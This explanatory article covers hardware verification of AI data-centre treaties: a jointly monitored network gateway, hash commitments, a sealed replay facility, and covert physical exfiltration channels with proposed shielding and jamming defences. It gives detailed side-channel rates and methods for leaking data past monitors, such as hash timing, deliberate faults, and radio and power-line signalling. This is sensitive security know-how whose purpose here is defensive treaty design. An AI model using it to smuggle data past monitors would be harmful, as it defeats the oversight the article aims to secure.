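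*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy every silo. In each silo, a Soviet sensor would detect whether a missile was present, sign that one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. If the sensor could send ten more bits, it could also identify its silo, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the Soviet Union would then know where every missile was.

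The American arms company TRW designed the scheme with the National Security Agency (NSA), according to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), which retells Simmons's account. Each silo would contain a sealed unit that could destroy itself if opened, and the Soviet Union would build the cryptographic part. Simmons spotted the flaw after the experts had approved the design and it had reached Sandia, which was helping with the hardware. The NSA thought the leak was possible in theory but easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

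Some details about the missiles and the treaty are uncertain, but these doubts don't concern the cryptography. ScienceBlogs links the scheme to a limit of 100 Minuteman missiles in SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979. A reader objected that the treaty required no such cut, so Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, another American missile. The Air Force considered hiding MX missiles among many shelters. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from a US defence information centre, describes a plan to put viewing ports in the shelter roofs so that Soviet satellites could confirm a shelter was empty.

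The original trick is also unclear, because Simmons wrote the account 20 years later from notes he no longer fully understood. *Nuclear Command and Control* illustrates the idea with a newer signature scheme, in which each signature depends on a random number. The sensor keeps picking new random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the silo's number, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and the resulting signature is valid. Simmons says the earliest channels carried only a couple of bits, but at two bits per report, five reports would still be enough to identify the silo.

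The operator of a monitored data centre would be in the same position as the Americans, hosting a device that a rival must be able to trust, but it would have much more to protect than the location of 100 missiles.

### Where the gateway sits

Cankaya and colleagues presented their gateway, the Secure Gateway Device, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The device sits just inside the front-end servers, so a chatbot's answer reaches it in plain text.

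A large site would need many gateways, perhaps one for each pod of several thousand chips, because a single gateway would have to track too many connections at once.

The gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust. Some parts belong to the prover and others to the verifier, and each side uses optical splitters to watch what the other's parts send. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some light passes from one into the other. It contains no electronics, and Cankaya suggests that both sides could inspect it under a microscope. If a thorough inspection would destroy the part, the operator could make it easy to replace, so that either side could take one to a laboratory without warning. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent each side from interfering with the links it watches.

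### Flipping a coin by XOR

The packet first reaches the active warden, the part of the gateway that cleans headers. Some header fields need a random value, and whoever picks that value can use it to send data. The prover could send out the results of a secret job, or the verifier could send out stolen text for its own spies to collect from the network.

Cankaya and colleagues therefore have the two sides generate the numbers together, using a coin-flip protocol:

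1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the numbers with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

For example, if the prover picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110, the result is

1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

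If the prover wanted the result to be 0001 and saw the verifier's number before choosing its own, it could pick 0111. The hashes prevent this because each side must choose its number before it sees the other's. As long as one side picks at random and keeps its number secret until both hashes have arrived, the other side cannot control the result, so each party needs to trust only its own device.

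In practice, the numbers have to be much longer, since anyone could reverse the hash of a four-bit number by trying all 16 possibilities. The devices also have to prepare them in advance. If each connection needs two 32-bit sequence numbers and a 16-bit port, a day's supply for 1,000 new connections a second takes up less than 1 GB. The warden uses the numbers in strict order, so both sides know which one comes next and can check through a splitter that the warden used it. Outsiders see only a random value.

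The side that reveals its number last still has an advantage, because it already knows the result and could refuse to continue if it doesn't like it. An agreement would have to treat such refusals as faults and limit how many each side may have.

### Hashing the packet

The warden cleans the header and re-times the packet, and then a processor that the verifier trusts hashes the payload. The hash does not cover the header, so the gateway could also hash the payload first.

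Each hash covers a group of packets, and the two sides agree on the size of the group. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a group is 150 packets with one token in each. If the site sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the other 40 tokens. The prover's manifest records this split, and if the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover has to produce both answers.

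Small groups mean more hashes to store but less work per challenge. One hash could cover a month of traffic, but checking it would mean replaying the whole month.

### Releasing the hash

The hash then travels to the verifier along its own fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover compares it with a hash computed from its own record of the traffic. A given group of packets has only one correct hash, so the verifier's processor cannot choose among several valid outputs as the Soviet sensor could. If the processor also signs its hashes, it needs a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each hash.

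The verifier's processor could still hide stolen data in the timing of the hashes or in properties of the light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a second re-timing device, which belongs to the prover. It regenerates the light and sends the hashes on its own schedule, as the gateway does with ordinary traffic. The prover could use this device to alter the hashes, so another splitter lets the verifier's processor compare what it sent with what the prover forwarded. The prover might also drop some hashes. Cankaya suggests the taps could guard against this by signing running summaries of all the hashes so far.

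If the prover compared hashes only after they were sent, a single false hash could leak 256 bits, enough for a whole encryption key, before the prover noticed. Because the prover owns the re-timing device, it could instead hold back each hash until its own computer had confirmed it.

### Guessing what a hash contains

Nobody can run a hash backwards, but the verifier could guess the content, hash each guess and look for a match. Suppose a packet contains one token inside a standard wrapper, and the model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. The verifier can hash all 200,000 possible packets in advance and look up every hash that arrives. A modern Bitcoin-mining chip computes about 200 trillion hashes a second, and at that speed hashing every possible packet would take a billionth of a second.

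Putting more tokens under each hash multiplies the possibilities. With n tokens there are 200,000ⁿ combinations, and the chip can try about 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. It can therefore cover every sequence up to a length of

log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens

Using 1,000 chips raises this only to 4.5 tokens. But real text is more predictable than a random string of tokens. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, one chip can cover about seven tokens in a month.

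Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or 100 packets under each hash. Ten tokens with 1,000 possibilities each give 10³⁰ combinations, which would take one chip about 160 million years to try. The delay for users would be small. At 30 milliseconds per token, words would appear in bursts about a third of a second apart.

Hashing 100 packets together is the safer of these two options. The assumption of 1,000 plausible values per token is too optimistic for stock phrases, such as a chatbot's standard refusal, and a verifier with a good language model could try the most likely sentences first. If each token had only two plausible values, ten tokens would give 1,024 combinations, which a laptop could check instantly, but a hundred tokens would still give about 10³⁰. However, no group size can hide a file that the verifier already has and wants to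 recognise.

### Storage and cost

The prover has to keep a record of what it sent for as long as the verifier may ask about it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a year of traffic from 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. They deliberately assume a wasteful format, in which every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead, and price storage at €500 per 28 TB hard drive.

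| What the parties store for a year | Size | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier: one hash per packet | 200 PB | €3.6 million |
| Verifier: one hash per 100 packets | 2 PB | €36,000 |
| Prover: every message in full | 1,260 PB | €22.5 million |
| Prover: only the tokens, at 4 bytes each | 25 PB | €450,000 |

The paper gives the sizes for one hash per packet and for full messages. The smaller figures apply savings that the paper suggests. Storing only the tokens works if the prover can rebuild each message exactly, which requires a fixed format.

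They estimate storage at under 1% of the data centre's cost. For the most expensive option, this holds if the data centre costs more than €2.25 billion, or €22,500 per GPU, which is plausible for a large AI site. The estimate covers only the drives, without backup copies, servers or electricity. It also leaves out incoming prompts, which would add about 10% even if they contained 20 times as many tokens as the answers.

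A year is a long time to keep network traffic. Cankaya notes that under a rule the US government withdrew in May 2026, civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels had to keep full recordings for 72 hours.

The hashing should be cheap. The designers propose a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They calculate that 13% of a $4,000 FPGA could hash about 410 Gbit/s, more than the 320 Gbit/s that the cluster in their example sends. They expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration gateway in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. A full-scale version meant to withstand a hostile government would need much more testing, and they give no estimate for that.

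### Checking the records without leaking them

The sealed facility that replays the work poses a greater risk to the prover than the gateway does. Its computers are more complex, some belong to the verifier, and they work directly on the prover's models and customers' data. A few kbit/s of leakage from the main data centre to the prover's colleagues may be tolerable, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits from this facility to the verifier could matter. The facility may need only three racks, so guards can watch it far more closely than a whole data centre.

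The verifier sends in its challenges over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The device contains at least three separate computers, with at least one each from the prover, the verifier and a third party. All the computers get the same data, and nothing leaves the device unless their results agree. This protects the prover only if the computers don't share a weakness, so they need different chips, software and suppliers.

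Replaying a large model takes powerful AI chips that are too complex for anyone to trust completely. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a small, simple computer that gives them the inputs but withholds the result the prover recorded, so that a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation instead of repeating that result. Withholding the result complicates the faster kind of replay, in which the chip receives the whole recorded answer at once. The simple computer would then have to compare something else, such as values from inside the model that the prover had also recorded.

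Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the prover show it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data, might eventually replace the facility. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,200 checks a day would occupy about 30 chips, which is affordable, but leading models are much larger. Such proofs also don't yet reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips, and the standard versions reveal the model's architecture. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan. The verifier would still need the gateway to record the traffic.

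### Leaking through deliberate faults

The verifier's computer in the facility could also signal by deliberately giving a wrong result. The three computers would then disagree and the facility would release nothing, which the verifier would notice. Cankaya counts each fault as one leaked bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if the verifier's equipment exceeds it.

The limit would have to be very low, because the verifier's computer can also choose which check to spoil. At 3,200 checks a day, a single fault in a month could fall on any of 96,000 checks:

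log₂ 96,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

One fault a month could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 16 months. The facility could reduce the leak by releasing a single verdict for the whole month, so that a fault would reveal at most one bit, but the verifier would then learn of a violation later.

### Why not use a chip that both sides trust?

A single chip that both governments trusted would make most of this unnecessary, but it is hard to prove that nobody has sabotaged a chip. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip's behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A saboteur could also tamper with circuit designs bought from another company, or swap the chip inside its package. A software update can't fix any of these.

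Even if a simple chip did the hashing, both sides would still have to trust a sophisticated processor, because the traffic arrives as light and the receiver that turns it into bits contains one.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for three decades. The radiation from a warhead can confirm that it is genuine, but it also reveals secrets about the design. An information barrier analyses the radiation inside a closed system and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. One such system, CIVET, uses simple hardware that both sides can inspect and software that they write together. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware for one specific comparison.

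According to Cankaya, efforts to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties have failed for all but extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes one review's conclusion that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". This is discouraging for AI because replaying a large model is far more complex than comparing two radiation measurements.

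Other treaty work came closer to the gateway's approach. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes seismic sensors for detecting banned nuclear tests. To ease suspicions of hidden functions, designers proposed that one side build several devices and the other take some apart, then use the rest. The sensor would also generate its signing key only after both sides had sealed the device. Otherwise, a government could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that an official had defected and forged it.

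The gateway reduces the need for shared trust but does not remove it. Both sides still have to trust the optical parts and the guards and cameras that stop anyone from replacing equipment. Each also needs processors of its own that the other has not sabotaged, which is hard if both buy them from the same factories. The design's main advantage is that an attacker would have to defeat several independent devices at once without leaving a trace.

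### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has built the complete gateway. Several of its parts exist separately, but mostly for owners who trust their own equipment.

| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps on ordinary links | In commercial use |
| Header cleaning and re-timing | Research prototype on a programmable switch |
| Header cleaning built into FPGA circuits | Not built |
| Hashing at full speed on an FPGA | Research designs, but no known product |
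| Passive splitters on the fastest internal links | Under study |
| Gateway with processors from both sides | Slow software simulation |
| Sealed facility with three parties' computers | Design only |

The taps have the longest record of use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network. About 100 US telecommunications companies use similar equipment for court-ordered surveillance. These examples show that taps can work at scale, but not that they can withstand a hostile government that owns the building.

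NetWarden, from 2020, is still the most advanced header cleaner. Cankaya would prefer an FPGA with the cleaning rules built into its circuits, because it would run no software for an attacker to corrupt. Cankaya considers building one the project most ready for engineers to start.

The engineering company Amodo Design has compared different kinds of tap by how much light they take from a link, how reliable they are and how much delay they add. It is now studying whether passive splitters work under realistic conditions on links that send 53 to 112 billion signals a second. The results will help determine whether the verifier can soon monitor the links between AI chips, or only the external ones.

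Nobody has published a full breakdown of the traffic that enters and leaves an AI data centre, although the cost estimates depend on it. The gateway's designers have not settled how to install and power the taps securely. They also need an alarm that signals when the two sides' processors disagree and that neither government can block or use to send secrets.

### False alarms

Another objection is that accidental faults could discredit the system. A cheating prover could blame a mismatch on such a fault, but if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, Cankaya expects the agreement would soon collapse. The mistaken belief before the 2003 war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction shows how dangerous it can be to act on ambiguous evidence.

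How easily a prover can hide false records depends on how often honest records fail the verifier's checks. Suppose the verifier makes 3,200 checks a day and one in 100,000 fails by accident. That gives about 12 false alarms a year. A prover that misreported 0.1% of its records would add more than 1,000 failures, too many to blame on accident. A prover that misreported one record in 100,000 would raise the total only to about 23, and each false record the verifier found would look much like an ordinary error.

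Cankaya proposes measuring the normal rate of false alarms beforehand and agreeing on an investigation procedure in which each step reveals more information. The records make this easier than investigating a suspicious photograph or an intercepted message. The facility can repeat a failed check on all three computers, which would expose a temporary fault in one of them. If the mismatch remains, the verifier can challenge many more records from the same machine or the same day. A faulty chip would tend to produce errors on one machine, while cheating might be linked to a particular customer or model.

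This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Cankaya leaves the investigation to future work because it is partly political. A procedure that reveals more at each step also gives the verifier a reason to raise false alarms, since the verifier might learn secrets from the investigation. The missile-counting scheme likewise had to stop each side from falsely accusing the other.

The splitters help settle disputes over whether the verifier's processor recorded the wrong hash. A prover might make that claim weeks after a failed check. But the prover received its own copy of the hash when the traffic left the building and could have compared the two immediately, so an agreement could require it to object within minutes or accept the record.

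## Can signals leave without using the network cables?

The gateway can clean and record only the traffic that reaches it. If a server can signal to a radio receiver outside the building, or to a probe on the power supply, the operator can bypass the gateway. Security researchers have demonstrated such physical channels for more than twenty years, mostly on computers that their owners kept off every network for safety. In those studies, a spy has to smuggle software onto the computer and place a receiver nearby. A data centre operator has an easier task because it chooses the software and owns the building.

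### How noise limits a signal

Any physical signal has to compete with noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel with evenly spread random noise can carry data reliably:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S and N are the signal and noise power at the receiver. The limit holds for every code, so the verifier doesn't have to guess which one the operator uses.

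MIRI applies the formula to a band 1 GHz wide. To hold it to 1 kbit/s, the verifier needs

log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

which gives S/N ≈ 0.0000007. The noise must be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the signal has to be about 62 dB below the noise. When a signal is this weak, its capacity is almost proportional to S/N, and each further 10 dB of suppression cuts the rate tenfold.

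### What software can send by itself

A computer's memory chips give off faint radio waves, and an ordinary program can vary these waves by changing how it reads and writes memory. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) used this method to send 1,000 bit/s over 3 metres with 2–4% of the bits wrong, and 100 bit/s over 7 metres with no errors.

*BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) had already reported a faster version, which reached 300 kbit/s with under 1% errors, enough to export a 70 GB model in about three weeks. The signal also passed through a 15 cm concrete wall. Their follow-up, *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel* (2022), reports both 300 kbit/s and a range of 6 metres, but not in the same test. The top speed needed an antenna close to the computer, and the rate at 6 metres was 1 kbit/s. That computer had a partly plastic case. For two computers in metal cases,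 the researchers found no usable signal beyond 4 metres.

A sender can also send data more slowly to reach farther. In *When LoRa Meets EMR*, Shen, Liu and colleagues spread each symbol over a long period so that a receiver could recover it even when the signal was far weaker than the noise. Outdoors, they received 1.25 bit/s from 137 metres away. They also wrapped a server in aluminium foil that weakened its radio waves by about 70 dB. A receiver still picked up data at nine of twelve places in the surrounding rooms, and at more than 8.6 bit/s at five of those places. At 8.6 bit/s, a 256-bit encryption key would take half a minute to send, and a 70 GB model would take around 2,000 years.

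Software can also signal through the power supply by making the processor alternate between heavy load and idling. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) clamped a probe around a desktop computer's power cable and read 1,000 bit/s without errors, which is the figure MIRI quotes. Results from a server were worse, with 1% errors at 200 bit/s and a quarter of the bits wrong at 500 bit/s. At the building's main electrical panel, where other equipment adds noise, they read only 10 bit/s even from the desktop. The experiments did not include an AI server, whose GPUs draw much more power.

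Magnetic signals carry data more slowly still, but low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal enclosures that block radio. *ODINI* (2018) used them to send data out of a shielded computer. Zhan and colleagues list its rate as 40 bit/s at 1.5 metres, with 30% of the bits wrong. If those errors are independent, even an ideal error-correcting code would leave only about 5 bit/s of usable data.

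### What a hidden transmitter adds

An operator could do much better by hiding purpose-built hardware in a server. Ultrasonic transducers, which turn electrical signals into sound too high to hear, can send data through air, metal or water. A modem can send data through power cables, as some household products already do.

The software figures in the table below come from the original experiments or from the comparison by Zhan and colleagues. The figures for hidden transmitters come from MIRI's literature survey.

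| Medium | Rate | Distance | Special transmitter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips | 300 kbit/s | Antenna beside the computer | No |
| Radio from memory chips | 1 kbit/s | 6 m | No |
| Radio from memory chips | 1.25 bit/s | 137 m | No |
| Power line, from a server | 200 bit/s | At the server's power cable | No |
| Magnetic field | 40 bit/s, with 30% errors | 1.5 m | No |
| Fan noise | 0.25 bit/s | 8 m | No |
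| Ultrasound in air | 180 kbit/s | 6 m | Yes |
| Ultrasound in steel | 17 Mbit/s | 6 cm | Yes |
| Ultrasound through two steel plates with fluid between them | 19 kbit/s | 11 cm | Yes |
| Power line, with a modem | Several Mbit/s | Not stated | Yes |
| Voltage in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimate) | 2 m | Yes |

The cooling-water figure is a calculation, not a measurement. MIRI assumes a two-metre column of treated water, a usable band of 100 kHz and a signal about 2,500 times stronger than the electrical noise. The Shannon–Hartley formula then gives

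100,000 × log₂(2,501) ≈ 1.1 Mbit/s

MIRI calculates a rate of 1.5 Mbit/s, but it treats the calculation as an order-of-magnitude estimate and uses the more cautious "hundreds of kbps".

The distances tested in metal are also short. A test through 6 cm of clean, flat steel, with gel to improve the contact, is weak evidence of how far sound would carry through a row of bolted racks.

### Two assessments a month apart

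In April 2026, Cankaya judged that physical channels pose "negligible risk" to a monitored data centre with some rudimentary defences. The fastest examples Cankaya cited then were radio signals at about 1,000 bit/s. Cankaya's May survey for MIRI lists rates up to 17,000 times higher and proposes a much more elaborate set of defences.

Most of the difference comes from a change in assumptions. The April note considers signals from equipment already in a server, and points out that many published attacks need parts a GPU server lacks, such as a speaker or a monitor. The May survey assumes that a government has hidden transmitters in places where even a trained inspector would not expect them.

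The April figure was too low even for servers without hidden hardware, at least when the receiver is very close. The 300 kbit/s radio channel needs only software on the sending side, and its developers had published it six years earlier.

### Enclosures and filters

MIRI's example defence surrounds each group of eight racks with a sheet-metal enclosure. One millimetre of steel blocks almost all radio waves at the frequencies memory chips use, so signals would escape mainly through the openings for air, water and cables. The air, water and cables would each pass through a duct with at least two right-angle bends. Some existing enclosures built to a US National Security Agency standard weaken radio signals by 100 dB, but AI racks need far more airflow and cabling than an ordinary shielded room.

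Other barriers deal with sound and electrical signals:

- air gaps between racks and soft mounts beneath them, to stop vibrations;
- a transparent tank where the cooling water falls through air, which interrupts sound in the water and would expose a hidden cable;
- electrical grounding for the pipes and the water;
- a sheet of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

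Power cables are harder to deal with because a filter has to let through the supply current at 50 or 60 Hz, and commercial filters also let through frequencies up to several kilohertz. With a 10 kHz band, MIRI calculates that one cable could carry 10 kbit/s if the signal were as strong as the noise, or 67 kbit/s if it were 100 times stronger. Each group has 64 power cables, so a group's total could reach 4.3 Mbit/s. The verifier therefore has to add noise to the cables as well, which MIRI expects would cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second.

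At 20 bit/s per cable, a group could still leak about 1.3 kbit/s. That is within the proposed ceiling of a few kbit/s, but the 174 groups in a 100,000-GPU cluster could together leak over 200 kbit/s if the operator could read every cable separately. The 10 bit/s result at the electrical panel suggests that reading them all from the main supply would be much harder.

### Jamming while listening

A jammer masks covert signals with noise, but it could also prevent the verifier's own sensors from detecting them. MIRI suggests two solutions. The jammer can pause at moments the operator cannot predict, while a sensor checks for signals. Or it can run continuously and share its noise pattern with the sensor, which subtracts the noise and checks what remains. Ordinary radios have removed 39 dB of jamming noise this way.

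The type of noise matters too. Computers deliberately vary the memory clock's frequency to spread out its radio emissions. The receiver built by Zhan and colleagues reverses this variation, which concentrates the signal and scatters unrelated noise. Random noise therefore had little effect on their channel, but noise that followed the clock's pattern disrupted it much more.

MIRI's formula also always adds the effects of the enclosure and the jammer. This is correct when the noise reaches the receiver at full strength. But in the example design the jammer sits inside the enclosure, so the metal weakens the noise as much as it weakens an outgoing signal. Suppose the signal starts 15 dB above the ordinary background noise, the jammer is 30 dB stronger than the signal, and the enclosure weakens both by 50 dB. Adding the two effects would put the signal 80 dB below the noise. Outside the enclosure,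 though, the jamming has fallen below the background, and the signal is only about 36 dB below the combined noise. The verifier would need a better enclosure or a second jammer outside it.

### Surprise inspections

Inspectors can check an enclosure by running a jammer inside and measuring what leaks out. They can also open servers, compare X-rays of the parts with a known good example, or take some racks away and dismantle them completely. A hidden transducer would be strong evidence of cheating, because an AI server has no legitimate use for one.

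MIRI estimates the materials for all these defences at $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the eight racks. The price of power filters is the main uncertainty, since manufacturers mostly make them to order. Materials for 174 groups would cost roughly $6 million to $26 million, which is less than the cost of destroying ten racks at $4 million each. This estimate excludes the cost of guards and inspections.

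Ten racks are also a small sample. If a tenth of the racks contained hidden transmitters, dismantling ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one, provided the inspectors recognised it. An operator that needs only a slow channel might modify a single rack. In a cluster of about 1,400 racks, dismantling ten would have a 0.7% chance of including that rack.

### Does the defender have the advantage?

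MIRI argues that the verifier has the advantage when the cluster is in a guarded building. The operator has to get its signal past the enclosure, the jammer and the sensors every time, and hide any special hardware from inspectors for years. The verifier can also put sensors inside the enclosure, where the signal is strongest, and keep their sensitivity secret. Placing sensors there partly addresses a problem found by Shen and colleagues, whose detectors missed more than half of the transmissions once shielding or distance had weakened the signal by over 22 dB, while their receiver could tolerate a loss of up to 78 dB. A sensor beside the rack would not face that loss, although it might mistake normal memory activity for a message.

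The argument is persuasive for whole models but much weaker for encryption keys and short answers, as with any bandwidth ceiling. MIRI is unsure whether the attacker or the defender would win a contest over hardware sabotaged during manufacture. Nobody has tested the defences from its three-week survey together, and MIRI expects governments would first want to build a prototype and have experts attack it.

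The prover would also object to jamming. Guri warns that a jammer creates a new security threat by bringing transmitters and antennas into a secure area. In this case the equipment would belong to a rival government, and noise that the prover cannot predict could carry stolen data. The two sides would have to generate the noise jointly, as they do for packet headers, or rely on the enclosure to contain it.

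MIRI also claims that its list of media is complete, and invites others to find gaps. Researchers keep finding new techniques. *SPECTER* (October 2026) describes a way to send data by switching the power to a computer's USB ports, which changes the behaviour of attached devices and produces radio signals. But radio is already on MIRI's list, and an enclosure that stops radio from memory chips should also weaken radio from a USB port. Defences that block a whole medium are therefore less likely to become outdated than defences against individual techniques. If time were short, MIRI would start with radio and power lines, where an operator can send data without hiding extra hardware in its servers.
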